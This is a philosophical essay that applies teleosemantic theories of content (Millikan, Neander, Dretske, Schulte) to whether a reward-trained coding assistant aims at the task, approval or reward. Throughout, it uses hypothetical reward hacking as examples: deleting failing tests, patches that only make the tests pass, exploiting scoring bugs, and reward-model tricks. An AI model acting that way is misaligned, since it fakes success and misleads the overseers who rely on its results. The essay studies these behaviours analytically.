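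A rival theory holds that a desire is satisfied by whatever result reinforces the behaviour that led to it, which seems to favour reward more directly. Papineau objects that successful behaviour doesn't always become something we want for its own sake. For example, someone who has bought chocolate at the corner shop for years may have no desire to visit the shop for its own sake. A model's reinforcement ends when the developers stop changing the weights, so on this theory nothing could satisfy its aims afterwards. Butlin's view is more plausible here. A system that can no longer learn can still be an agent, because its past learning explains what it does.

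Each bug report is also new, which creates a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against Papineau. Probably nobody has ever wanted to dance round a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns, so if someone now wants to, the desire has no history of selection to give it content. The obvious reply is that we build new desires from older parts. Training could likewise give the assistant a general aim, such as fixing whatever the report describes, and each report would fill in the details. But training could just as well give it the general aim of satisfying whatever grader is in use.

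### The underdetermination argument

The argument that training leaves a policy's target open has four premises.

1. A policy's target depends on what training selected its behaviour for.
2. Training selects behaviour only through the rewards that follow it.
3. When two targets call for the same output, the reward for that output favours neither of them.
4. During training, the intended task, approval and reward nearly always called for the same output.

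If all four are true, the history of training does little to settle which of the three the policy aims at.

Someone could reject premise 1 by saying that a policy's target is whatever it would pursue in new situations, and that its history is only evidence of that target. This makes the question easier to test, but we then need to decide which new situations count and what would make the policy's behaviour in one of them a mistake.

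Premise 2 leaves out what the model learned before it received any reward. It had already been trained on a lot of text about people fixing bugs, so it may have been disposed to fix them from the start, and rewards may only have strengthened that disposition. This is a serious objection, but the training text also describes students who cram for exams and programmers who cheat on tests, so it could have prepared the model for any of the three targets.

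One objection to premise 3 is that the update depends on the weights as well as the reward, so two networks that give the same answer with the same probability can change in different ways. Any reasoning the assistant writes out is also part of the output, so rewarding a good patch that follows the thought "the tests only check the total" makes that thought more likely next time. Reward can therefore strengthen a target that already guides the model. But it would have strengthened either of the other two in the same way, so premise 3 still holds as a claim about what the reward favours.

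Premise 4 says "nearly always", which leaves some exceptions, and these might decide between the three targets. They can count against the task or approval, but much less easily against reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to work out what a large reward shows about our wishes. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied us, and "no observation can refute that". Somebody or something sends a reward in every rewarded episode, so the hypothesis always fits. That doesn't make it true, and an agent that knew something about people might find it absurd, but its reasons would have to come from something other than the rewards.

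### A thousand episodes

Suppose the assistant trains on 1,000 episodes, each with a reward of 1 or 0. In 970, the correct answer gets both approval and reward. In 20, only a wrong but polished answer gets approval and reward. In the last 10, a scoring bug rewards an answer that is neither correct nor approved. Imagine three policies, one that always gives the correct answer, one that always gets approval, and one that always gets reward.

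| Episodes | Aims at task | Aims at approval | Aims at reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 970 ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 with a polished wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 with a scoring bug | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average reward | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The ordinary episodes can't separate the policies. Once a model solves one of these prompts every time, its expected reward there is 1. With that as the baseline, another success has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0 and produces no update.

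In the other 30 episodes, different outputs can earn different rewards. Suppose that, on one prompt, a polished wrong answer earns 1 and the correct answer earns 0, and the model gives the polished answer two-thirds of the time and the correct one otherwise. The baseline is the average reward, 0.67, so the polished answer counts as +0.33 and the correct one as −0.67. The update therefore makes the correct answer less likely.

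Small differences in average reward can compound over training. If three tendencies started with equal shares of the model's behaviour, and each round of training simply multiplied a tendency's share by its average reward, then after 100 rounds aiming at reward would have about 71 per cent of the total, aiming at approval 26 per cent and aiming at the task 3 per cent.

Real training changes the probabilities of particular answers rather than choosing among whole policies like this. A model could keep trying to fix bugs in general while learning 30 local exceptions. It would also earn 1.00, with exactly the same rewards as a model that aimed at reward. We could tell the two apart only by giving them something new, such as a scoring bug that neither had encountered. The model that aimed at reward would exploit the scoring bug if it found it, while the other would probably fix the page.

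The update also compares only the answers that the model tries. Suppose each attempt at a prompt with a scoring bug has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the rewarded answer, and the algorithm samples eight attempts for each of the ten prompts. The chance that none of the 80 attempts produces it is about 92 per cent. In that case, every attempt scores 0, the baseline is 0, and the model learns nothing from the bug.

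Suppose the developers repaired the grader so that it rewarded correct answers and nothing else. The policy that aims at the task would then average 1.00. The policy that aims at approval would still give the polished wrong answer in 20 episodes and score 0 there, so it would average 0.98, assuming that raters approve of the correct answer in the 10 episodes that used to have the scoring bug. Training would now favour the task over approval, but it wouldn't favour the task over reward unless the policy that aims at reward misjudged the grader, because that policy gives whichever answer it predicts will score 1.

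Papineau's account doesn't choose a target by comparing these averages. A vervet's call can mean "eagle" even if most calls are false alarms, and mending the page can also be a function of the assistant's behaviour even if it went unrewarded in 30 episodes out of 1,000. In the other 970, mending the page helped to earn the reward, if the tests detected it. But passing the tests helped too, so the account still needs a reason to choose the mended page over the passed tests, and that reason can't depend on where we choose to draw the edge of the system.

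## Accounts that look at what the user of a signal needs

Papineau's test for the assistant's target depended on where we drew the edge of the system. Ruth Millikan instead chooses between near and far links by looking at whatever uses a signal and working out what the signal had to correspond to for that user to do its job.

### From a beaver's splash to frog food

A beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers nearby dive for cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example of Millikan's to explain the theory. The beaver that splashes produces the signal, and the beavers that dive are its consumers. To find out what a splash means, we first ask how diving has benefited beavers in a way that helps explain why they still dive when they hear one. Diving has saved them from predators. We then ask what the splashes had to correspond to on those occasions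 for diving to help. They had to correspond to danger at the time and place of the splash. Diving when there is no danger only wastes energy, so a splash without danger is a mistake.

Millikan calls such a circumstance a Normal condition, with a capital N because it need not be usual. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye, though only the successes count. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, quotes her original definition of the relevant kind of explanation. To give one, one starts with the structure of the mechanism, adds conditions that were the same across as many past successes as possible, and deduces from these and the laws of nature how the mechanism did its job. The content comes from the least detailed explanation that meets this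 definition.

Signals usually belong to families, and a rule connects each signal in a family with a different state of the world. A honeybee's waggle dance varies in length and direction, and the bees that follow it vary their flight to match. Those flights have found nectar only when the dance's length corresponded to the nectar's distance and the dance's direction to the nectar's direction. This rule gives a meaning even to a dance with a length and direction that no bee has danced before.

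In the frog, the consumer of the signal is the mechanism that catches prey, and its job is to supply food. It did that job when the signal corresponded to food within reach, so the signal means that there is frog food there. It doesn't mean that there is a certain retinal image, or light causing that image, because neither has ever fed a frog. The theory seems to have solved the distality problem simply by tying the signal's meaning to what fed the frog.

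An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a doubt about this. A frog can't use food it doesn't detect, and it detects food only if light from the food forms an image on its retina. So the near links, such as that image, were also necessary for past successes. Artiga replies in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that we should hold the signal fixed and ask what else the consumer needed. The image mattered only because it produced the signal. If a stray nerve impulse had set off the signal just as a fly went by, the frog would still have eaten. This seems a good answer for the frog, but it only rules out links that come before the signal.

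### Signals that say what to do

Splashes, dances and prey signals all describe how things are, whereas a target is something to bring about. Millikan explains the difference with a grocery list, an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is used for shopping, but in the list when it is used as an inventory. The content of a descriptive representation, like the inventory, is the condition that must hold for its users to do their job in the way that worked before. A directive representation, like the shopping list, has the function of guiding its users to produce its content.

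Millikan concludes that a simple signal can have two contents at once, one that describes a situation and one that directs behavior. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means that there is food here now, because the chicks benefit from coming only if there is. It also means "come here and eat", because its function is to get them to do that.

Millikan also explains how a new desire can have a function. A chameleon's skin has a mechanism that matches its colour to the background, and any colour this mechanism produces has the function of hiding the animal, even if no chameleon has been that colour before. In the same way, she thinks, even a desire to climb Mount Everest backward can have a function, because a mechanism for forming desires produced it. She extends functions to learned behaviour and artefacts as well as to organs and instincts. She was not writing about reward training,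 but if we apply her account to it, a new bug report poses no special difficulty. Training could have given the coding assistant a mechanism for turning reports into aims, and its aim for this report would get its function from that mechanism, though we would still have to work out what the mechanism was for.

### Three possible consumers

Some of the network's later layers are one candidate for the user of the signal. Suppose the earlier layers enter a certain state, D, when they process code that can take a payment twice, and the later layers use D to select which lines to edit. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that a match like the one between D and this fault amounts to representation only if the network exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task. Assume the network does. In the episodes where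 D helped to earn reward, the code could take the payment twice at that point, and editing it there removed the fault. So D means something like "payment can run twice here", which is about the shop's code and not about approval or reward.

What D represents about the code is fairly definite, but D might also direct the later layers to do something, and what it directs them to do is much less clear. D led them to write a patch, the patch fixed the page, the fixed page passed the tests, and passing the tests earned a reward. Artiga's method can't settle which of these results D directs the layers to produce, because all of them come after the signal.

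A second candidate is the optimiser, the algorithm that changes the weights. Its signal is the reward number, and the grader is the producer. Like the hen's call, the number could have two contents. It directs the optimiser to make an output more probable, and it may also describe that output. If the optimiser's job is to make the assistant better at mending shops, its past successes depended on high numbers going to patches that mended them. A reward of 1 then means "this did the task", and a scoring fault that gives 1 to a blank patch produces a false signal. But if the optimiser's job is only to raise the average reward, the number doesn't have to correspond to anything about shops, because the optimiser could do that job just as well with a grader that scored patches by their length.

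The first description of its job is more plausible, since people keep using and copying these algorithms for the models they produce. But this is only a conclusion about what the reward represents, and the model could still aim at something else.

The third candidate is the people who use the outputs. A programmer at the shop reads in the note that the double charge is fixed, and installs the patch. This helps the shop only if the double charge really is fixed, so the content is about the intended task. But the words would mean this anyway, because English speakers and readers established their meaning long before anyone trained the assistant. Millikan allows the function of a public expression to conflict with a speaker's purpose in using it, as in a deliberate lie. The note would therefore still be about the double charge even if the assistant was trying only to impress a rater.

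Raters also use the outputs. A rater needs the note to be accurate to pick the better patch, so raters' use of the outputs doesn't make approval the content.

### Does reward feed the weights?

Someone could argue that the optimiser settles the matter after all:

1. Training preserves a disposition because of the number that follows it, whatever produced the number.
2. The number is therefore to the assistant's dispositions what food is to the frog's prey-catching mechanism.
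3. The frog's signal is about food because food explains the mechanism's past successes.
4. By the same reasoning, the assistant's behaviour is aimed at reward.

The first premise is true of the policy gradient, which uses only the reward number. But a Normal explanation describes how the successes actually came about. A frog fed through a tube would survive as well as one that caught flies, but tube-feeding doesn't help explain why frogs snap. If the assistant earned nearly all its rewards by mending pages, the mended pages belong in the explanation, even though the same number could have come from elsewhere.

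The second premise is the weakest. The frog's snapping leads to food, then nourishment, then offspring that inherit the mechanism. The assistant's patch leads to a mended page, then a verdict, a numerical reward and a change to the weights. The reward comes near the end of its chain, so it looks more like the frog's reproductive success than like the fly. Reproductive success also preserves the frog's mechanism whatever brought it about, yet Millikan doesn't say that the signal is about offspring. She says it is about food, because the prey-catching system's job is to supply food, while other systems digest it and produce the offspring.

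A defender of the argument could reply that the assistant has no stomach. Everything between the patch and the update happens outside the assistant, so nothing in its structure marks where one system's job ends and the next begins. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't support reward as the answer, because it leaves us without a reason to stop at the mended page, the passed tests or the reward number.

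The third premise is true of the frog, but it concerns a descriptive signal. The food has to be there when the frog snaps, whereas the reward doesn't exist yet when the assistant writes its patch. The closest thing to food would be the fact that the grader will reward a patch like this one. That fact held in every rewarded episode because the assistant can't succeed without it, and the same is true of a working computer.

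### Gravity and the scoring program

The frog also needed oxygen and gravity, and nobody thinks its signal is about them. The older encyclopedia entry suggests that Millikan could exclude them with her own requirement that a signal's content must Normally vary with the signal. Gravity is the same whether or not the signal occurs. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar answer from her interpreters, who count only conditions specific to the signal. Artiga assumes that asking for the least detailed explanation will exclude gravity too.

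A scoring program that always worked is like gravity in this respect, because it recorded the result whether the bug was a double charge or a misspelt label. D occurred with double charges and not with misspelt labels, so D is about double charges. Under the variation requirement, then, the fact that no episode could succeed without the scoring program does not make the assistant's states about that program.

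But real graders can vary. Suppose some training prompts came with tests that checked only whether the page loaded, and the assistant learned to recognise these tests. When it saw them, it entered a state T and wrote a quick patch that didn't fix the bug. T helped to earn rewards by corresponding to a fact about the grader that varied from prompt to prompt. The requirement that excluded the scoring program from D's content therefore allows T's content to include the tests. Even so, T only describes the tests, and another assistant might use the same state to decide when to write better ones.

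Some conditions for success do vary but still don't seem to belong in the content. The philosopher Richard Hall pointed out that an infected fly or a nearby crow could bring the frog disease or death instead of a meal. Neander argued that, on Millikan's theory, the signal should then mean something like "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby", and so on. The equivalent for D would be "payment can run twice here, in a way the tests will detect". The clause about the tests is a more awkward addition than the one about the crow, because it makes a content about the shop partly about the grader.

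Millikan answers that the producer must have the function of making signals that correspond to the whole condition, and that it can have this function only if it is sensitive to signs of that condition. Nothing that reaches a frog's eye indicates whether a fly is infected. But an assistant may have plenty of signs of what the tests will detect, since the test files are often in the same folder as the code. So although Millikan's answer keeps crows out of the content of the frog's signal, it doesn't keep the grader out of the content of D if the assistant reads the tests before it starts.

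Martínez thinks the answer fails even for animals. The example is one of Millikan's, which Neander used in her objection. A male hoverfly has a detector that responds to passing shadows and sends him after females, but he reproduces only if the female is fertile. Millikan denies that the detector carries information about fertility, because a female that sets it off is no more likely to be fertile than any other female. Martínez replies that a fertile female is still more likely to be nearby when the detector fires.

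Some invented numbers show how both can be right. Suppose one passing object in ten is a female hoverfly, 80 per cent of females are fertile, and the detector responds to 90 per cent of females and 5 per cent of everything else. Before the signal, the chance that a passing object is a fertile female is 8 per cent. After it, the chance is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.8\times 0.9}{(0.1\times 0.9)+(0.9\times 0.05)}\approx 0.53.$$

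If we already know that the object is female, the signal doesn't change the chance that she is fertile, which remains 80 per cent. But the male doesn't already know that she is female. Martínez reports that Millikan, in private communication, was willing to accept "fertile female" as the content and stop there. Martínez sees no principled place to stop, since most fertile females also live long enough to reproduce, and there are reasons for that too.

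The same calculation applies to D even if the assistant never sees a test. If the tests could detect most of the double charges in training, D raises the probability of a detectable double charge. Millikan can accept "fertile" without much trouble, because the hoverfly's signal is still about a female hoverfly. Accepting "detectable by the tests" would be a bigger problem here, because whether the tests matter to the assistant is part of what we are trying to find out.

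### Selection by the developers

Developers do some of the selecting alongside the training algorithm. They can save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and release the one that works best. They can also replace a grader that rewards the wrong patches, or withdraw a model that customers complain about. If they base these choices on whether shops stop charging people twice, then the fixed page helps explain why this model is in use and others are not.

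A fly matters to a frog's survival even though it affects that survival only through the nutrients that reach the frog's blood. Similarly, the page can matter even if the developers learn about it only from another score or a complaint. Calling that score or complaint just another grader therefore doesn't show that the page is irrelevant.

A more serious problem is that this selection may have little effect. It can favour one target over another only if the saved versions differ in what they aim at and the difference affects the shops. Choosing one version out of sixteen provides at most as much information as the answers to four yes-or-no questions, whereas 1,000 pass-or-fail episodes can provide up to 1,000 answers. On Millikan's theory, weak or occasional selection can still give something a function, as with the eyeblink. But the developers are choosing a finished model, and their wanting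 mended pages from it doesn't show why its internal states were retained.

Replacing the grader has a more direct effect, because it changes what later rewards correlate with. It also strengthens the case that the reward number is supposed to track the task. But the new grader still acts on the weights through a number. There are therefore two selection processes, one that keeps dispositions because they score well and one that keeps models because they are useful. A sheepdog has a similar double history if breeders selected it for herding and a shepherd then trained it with biscuits. Deciding which part of that history is the real one would not tell us what the dog wants.

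### The kimu

Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to show that what benefits an animal can differ from what it seems to want. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. The mutation spread only because the climb kept them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

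On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf here, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski finds this very hard to believe. A kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one in front of it. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

Millikan accepts that her theory has this consequence and denies that it is a problem. In her view, the property a state represents need not be the property that causes it. A tortoise can recognise something as food even though it can't see that the thing is nutritious. Price defends the same reading on the grounds that we attribute contents in order to make sense of behaviour, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But people do climb hills to watch the sunrise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and the wish to avoid snorf makes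 a poor explanation of why a kimu would run towards a crowd of them. (Neander's theory, which looks at what a signal responds to, gives the more natural answer that B means red.)

An assistant that had learned to repair pages, and had no representation of its grader, would be quite like a kimu. Repaired pages would correspond to red, and reward to safety from the snorf. The assistant would repair a bug even if the repair would score 0, just as the kimu runs to the flag. If we said that it was really aiming at reward and had made a mistake, we would be attributing an aim that explained nothing about what it did.

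We can also reverse the roles. Imagine an assistant that works only to get passing test results, and that developers released because its patches usually mended the shops. Passing tests are now like red, and the mended page is like safety. Judging by the developers' benefit, we would have to say that this assistant aims at mended pages, even while it is deleting the test that its patch fails. That is no more believable. The kimu case is therefore evidence against reading a target directly from a benefit, whoever receives it, and does not favour the task over reward.

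The comparison is less close for a model trained on text about software tests and reinforcement learning, because such a model may well recognise a grader, whereas a kimu can't recognise a snorf. To find out whether the model's behaviour depends on recognising a grader, we would have to see what it does when mending the page and getting a high score require different patches. Knowing what the optimiser needed wouldn't answer this. Price's defence depends on the same evidence. A desire to mend the page makes good sense of careful edits to the payment code, but not of a patch that checks for the test's customer number and returns the expected total.

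Scientific explanation may also require contents that the consumer's needs don't supply. In *How Frogs See the World* (2012), Schulte proposes that we judge a theory by whether its contents fit our best explanations of what animals do. According to Schulte, the content "frog food" fails this test because it includes being food but leaves out being small, dark and moving. To explain why a frog snaps at a pellet, we have to mention what the pellet looks like. Similarly, to explain why an assistant stops work as soon as the tests pass, we have to mention the tests, even if people kept the assistant because its patches fixed shops.

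### Which consumer?

On Millikan's account, a signal's producer and consumer must have become suited to cooperate through natural selection or learning, so we can't choose any consumer we like. This counts against the shop's programmers if they began using the assistant only after its weights were final, since their needs could not have shaped it. They are better candidates if their complaints guided later training. The optimiser uses the reward number but never reads D. Only the later layers both use D and developed alongside the layers that produce it, so they are the best candidate for the consumer that fixes what D means.

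For a descriptive state, this choice gives a useful answer. D is about the code, and perhaps the tests too if the assistant is sensitive to them. To identify the assistant's target, we need the content of a directive state, which depends on what the later layers have the function of producing. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* says the consumer's part is to make the world match the sign by its own activities. The later layers can't do this alone for any of the three candidates, because even mending the page requires a computer to run the patch. But Millikan allows that a desire may need favourable outside circumstances to be fulfilled, and a working grader could be one of them.

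So the consumer account moves the problem to choosing the consumer and, once we have chosen the later layers, deciding what their job is. The second choice looked easy for the frog because different parts of its body catch food and digest it, but training doesn't assign mending the page and earning the reward to different parts of the model.

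## Accounts that look at what a signal responds to

The consumer account left open what function the assistant's later layers have. Karen Neander, Fred Dretske and Peter Schulte start instead with the mechanism that produces a signal and the things that trigger it. They wrote about perception in people and animals, so applying their theories to a trained model extends them.

### Neander's two conditions

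A system responds to something, in Neander's sense, when that thing causes it to do something. For example, red light might cause a visual system to enter a certain state. If the system exists partly because earlier systems of its kind responded to red in this way, then responding in this way is one of its functions, and the state is about red.

A signal's cause has to set it off through the right property. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, sets out Neander's test with the toad's T5(2) cells. A worm is both food and a small, long thing moving lengthwise. Cardboard with that shape and movement also sets off the cells, while food without them does not, so the cells respond to the shape and movement.

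Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that a system never had. A frog's eye doesn't respond to nutritional value, so on this account the frog's signal isn't about food. The eye doesn't respond to the absence of infection either, so the infected fly that was a problem for Millikan isn't a problem here. A frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake, but its signal can be wrong in other cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with a damaged thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will mistakenly try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

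This doesn't yet exclude the image on the retina, because the toad does respond to that. Neander therefore has two conditions for a perceptual state to be about a remote cause and not a nearer one:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing the state in response to the remote cause.
2. If selection also favoured it for producing the state in response to the nearer cause, this was because responding to the nearer cause was a means of responding to the remote one, and not the other way round.

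The toad responds to the worm by responding to an image, not the other way round. Garson describes the same asymmetry in terms of information, with the image carrying information about the worm but not vice versa.

Under these conditions, Schulte's toad represents potassium, because it responds to the insect's redness as a means of responding to the potassium that causes the redness. Neander would have to change the second condition or accept that some perceptual states are about hidden properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte thinks smell may provide real examples.

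### What a reward model's score is about

Suppose the reward model gives the assistant's patch and note a high score. No rater has read them, so nobody's approval of them could have caused the score. Earlier raters shaped the reward model, but only as an engine's design shapes what happens when someone turns the key. Dretske calls the turn of the key a triggering cause and the design a structuring cause. As Balthazar explains, Neander's functions involve triggering causes. On Neander's account, then, the score is about whichever properties of the patch and note triggered it, not about approval.

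We can look for these properties as the cardboard test does, by keeping the note and breaking the patch. If the score stays the same, the reward model was probably responding to the note. If the score falls whenever the code would charge customers twice, however it is written, the reward model is sensitive to the fault itself. Training will have favoured this sensitivity if the programmers who compared earlier patches preferred the ones that worked. By the second condition, the score is then about whether the patch works, and the reward model tracks this through its responses to particular lines of code.

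The potassium problem arises here too, because the patch has its own causes. An assistant that has understood the bug tends to write a better patch and a clearer note. The reward model may respond to that understanding by responding to the patch and the note, in which case the score is about what the assistant understood. This is less odd than the potassium case, since teachers often say that a mark reflects a pupil's understanding, but the assistant's understanding is not one of our three candidates.

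On Dretske's account, the score could more easily indicate approval, because one thing can indicate another without being its effect. The patch causes the score, and would also cause the approval if a rater read it. But his strict definition of indicating requires that the score make approval certain when background conditions hold. A reward model falls well short of that, since even a large gap in scores makes a rater's preference only probable.

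### A policy that never receives its reward

The assistant reads the bug report, the shop's files and the output of the commands it runs. It doesn't read its reward, which comes after it has submitted its patch. An episode's reward therefore never caused any of the assistant's states during that episode. Selection can't have favoured the assistant for sensing something it never sensed, so by Neander's first condition none of its perceptual states is about that reward. The reward does affect later episodes by changing the weights, but it does so as a structuring cause.

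This result applies only to perception. As Millikan and others have pointed out, a thought about tomorrow is not caused by tomorrow, and the same is true of an aim, which is about something that hasn't happened yet. The assistant was also trained on a great deal of text about tests and rewards before its reward training began, so it could have a concept of reward without ever having sensed one. This doesn't settle whether such a concept guides its behaviour.

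Let K be the state that makes the assistant stop editing and submit its patch. The assistant treats whatever K means as success, whether that is the page being fixed or the tests passing. This is only a clue to the assistant's target, because an agent can stop for other reasons. A student stops writing when an exam ends, for example, without having aimed for the exam to end.

What K responds to can depend on the traces of grading that the assistant can see. Suppose the assistant can run the tests before it submits, and K occurs when the log shows no failures. The fixed page makes the tests pass, the tests produce the log, and the log triggers K. If the tests detect double charges, the page, the test result and the log all meet the first condition. The second condition then selects the page, because the assistant responds to the page through the test result and to the test result through the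 log.

If the tests check only that the page loads, fixing the double charge has no effect on the log, so it fails the first condition and K is about whether the page loads. That is still a fact about the shop, but not the one the developers cared about. If the assistant also sometimes gets a clean log by deleting a failing test, and is rewarded for it, K responds to clean logs whether they come from fixed pages or deleted tests. The best candidate for its content is then that no test fails.

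Neander's talk of means also hides a difference between the toad and the assistant. The toad responds to worms by way of images, and responding to images was useful only because worms caused them. The assistant responds to the page by way of the test result, but responding to the result was useful because the score depended on it, whether or not the page had been fixed. Neander's condition concerns how a system manages to respond, so it supports taking the page as the content. Someone who thought usefulness should decide the content would choose the test result.

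Developers could also put an earlier score in the prompt, for example by telling the assistant that its last attempt scored 0.4 and asking for another. That score is a cause the assistant can sense, and training could favour responding to it. But the second condition selects whatever lowered the score, such as a bug in the earlier patch that the grader detected, rather than the score itself. So visible grading lets the assistant have perceptual states about grading, though still not about the reward for its current attempt.

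### The doorbell, the voltmeter and the kangaroo rat

Dretske's first solution, from 1981, had one part to exclude content that is too far away and another to exclude content that is too near. The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* explains the first part with a doorbell. When someone presses the button, we hear the bell, not the button. If a short circuit makes the bell ring when nobody is at the door, our hearing still carries information about the bell but no longer about the button. Our hearing carried information about the button only because the button was linked to the bell, so Dretske counts the bell as what we primarily represent.

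By this criterion, Schulte's toad represents redness and not potassium. The criterion also supports the view that K represents the test result rather than the page. If someone made the tests pass or fail at random, K would still carry information about the test result, but not about the page.

The test can't explain why we hear the bell and not our own eardrums, since the eardrum stands between us and the bell just as the bell stands between us and the button. Dretske's explanation was that information can arrive in different ways. A voltmeter's pointer can register a voltage only through a current, a magnetic field and a turning force, so its position carries information about all of these. But a belief that Elmer has died could come from a newspaper, a friend or having been there, and the belief doesn't carry information about which.

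By 1986 Dretske had built this idea into a theory of functions. Garson illustrates it with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound and enters the same state either way. The state is about the snake, rather than its look or its sound, because the snake is what the two routes have in common. Dretske thought there was no principled way to settle what a state is about in a creature with only one route, like the magnetic bacteria.

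But the state could still be about "the look or the sound". Dretske's answer was to require learning. If the rat can learn that a certain smell indicates snakes, and later learn other signs, then no final list of triggers can be the state's content over time, but "snake" can. Similarly, if the assistant can recognise a fixed page from the test log, the shop's payment ledger and tracing the code, and can keep learning new signs, then K is about the page.

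### When the learning stops

Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, when the list of signs the rat ever learned is complete, and that the state could be about that list. Loewer wondered whether Dretske might count the signs an animal could have learned, but wasn't sure this would work. Dan Ryder, in a comment on *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, adds that the longest list is as constant over time as the snake is. Ryder also sees no reason why a state's function shouldn't change as the animal learns. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, goes further and argues that the appeal to learning fails to show how misrepresentation is possible.

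Garson thinks Dretske put the point badly, because the rat has a mechanism whose function is to respond to whatever signs its learning process recruits, and none whose function is to respond to a particular list of signs. Any fixed list is therefore the wrong content at every stage of the rat's life. This seems to answer Loewer, provided that we can say what the learning process is for.

The end of training resembles death in this respect, because training connects no more signs with K once the developers stop changing the weights. But it is less final, since the developers can resume training from a saved copy, and the assistant can learn a new sign within a single session, for example by reading that this shop records duplicate payments in a certain file. Loewer's suggestion about signs that a creature could have learned is therefore more promising for a model than for a dead rat.

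Garson's answer is harder to transfer. The optimiser strengthens the connection between a sign and K if submitting a patch because of that sign tends to earn reward. As long as the grader is accurate, these will be signs of mended pages. But if a faulty grader passes any patch that contains a certain comment, the optimiser will connect that comment with K as well, once the assistant happens to try it. The list of signs is open-ended, as Dretske wanted, but which signs it includes depends on the score.

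### One task with many graders, and many tasks

Suppose the developers train the assistant only on fixing double charges, in many different shops. Four accurate graders take turns: a test suite, an audit of the payment ledger, a panel of programmers, and a program that reloads the page and counts the charges. The assistant fixed the page in every rewarded episode, but each grader passed only a quarter of those episodes. By Dretske's reasoning, this counts in favour of the view that the assistant aims at fixing the page rather than at satisfying any particular grader.

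Now suppose there are a hundred equally common tasks, such as fixing double charges, correcting misspelt labels and translating menus. The assistant fixes a double charge in only about one in a hundred rewarded episodes, but its output scores well in all of them. Adding graders therefore makes the task easier to identify as the common factor in rewarded episodes, whereas with more tasks the high score is the only thing those episodes share. Companies train general-purpose assistants on this kind of mixture.

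The score is a common factor even with one task, so comparing the four graders leaves both the page and the score as candidates. Changing the grader can't rule out the score, because training strengthens only successes that are rewarded.

If the graders are accurate, the hundred tasks also have in common that the assistant did what the prompt asked. On any account that looks at what a state responds to, "doing what the prompt asked" has an advantage over "scoring well", even though it sounds just as abstract, because the assistant can compare its draft with the prompt but never reads the reward. If nothing in the input shows how anyone will grade the work, K can respond to how well the draft fits the request but not to a particular grader. If the prompt includes a marking scheme, K could respond to how well the draft fits the scheme.

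Using several graders also changes which behaviour training favours. With four graders used equally often, a trick that works on only one of them scores 1 in a quarter of the episodes and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.25, while mending the page averages 1.00. If that grader were the only one, the trick would also average 1.00. But an assistant that could tell which grader it faced, and knew a trick for each, would average 1.00 against all four. Its successes would then share a high score but not a mended page, so the variety of graders would be a reason to think that K is about scoring well.

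### Schulte's constancy mechanisms

Schulte keeps Neander's basic idea but replaces her second condition. On his account, a perceptual state has distal content only if a constancy mechanism produces it. Such a mechanism gives the same result for an unchanged object when the stimulation from it varies, so a sheet of paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. In an example of Schulte's that Balthazar quotes, an object one centimetre high produces a retinal image 2 degrees high when it is far from the toad and 32 degrees high when it is close. The toad's cells respond both times, so the object causes every response even though the image differs.

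Schulte adds a naturalness condition, under which the content is the cause least like a list of alternatives. This excludes "a 2-degree image or a 32-degree image or ...". If several causes are equally natural, Schulte uses an immediacy condition to select the nearest, so the toad represents the insect's redness and not its potassium.

Garson has three objections. First, constancy mechanisms are only one way of getting from many stimuli to one state, and they seem to work within a single sense, whereas a rat can detect a snake by sight, sound or touch. Schulte's argument for requiring them is Dretske's argument for any mechanism that connects many stimuli with one state, so the narrower requirement has no support of its own. Schulte could say that he only wants to explain perception, but Garson would still prefer the more general theory. Second, Garson considers the naturalness condition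 ad hoc because it only rules out lists, while Dretske's appeal to learning explains why a list is the wrong content. Third, Garson denies that the potassium case, which the immediacy condition is meant to solve, is a distality problem.

Garson recommends putting Dretske's solution into Neander's theory. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms are mistaken and that the Dretskean alternative isn't viable, partly because of a problem about changing response functions.

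The dispute about the senses makes little difference to the coding assistant, since logs, ledgers and comments all reach it as text. The naturalness condition matters more. A rule against lists would count against the intended tasks in the run with a hundred of them, because "the double charge is gone, or the label is right, or the menu is in French" is a list. It would favour a single property such as scoring well. But Ryder points out that some of our concepts do cover a list, as "jade" covers the two minerals jadeite and nephrite.

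Balthazar raises two problems that have close counterparts in training. In the first, an animal has a constancy mechanism but evolved in surroundings so uniform that the same object always produced the same stimulation. The object and the stimulation would then cause the animal's state equally regularly, and we couldn't use a capacity the animal had never exercised to decide which of them the state represents. Balthazar thinks Schulte could probably solve this problem or accept it. But a training run with only one grader raises much the same problem. The assistant may have learned a dozen ways to recognise a mended page from the text it read earlier, but if it only ever sees one kind of test log, a clean log causes K as regularly as a mended page does.

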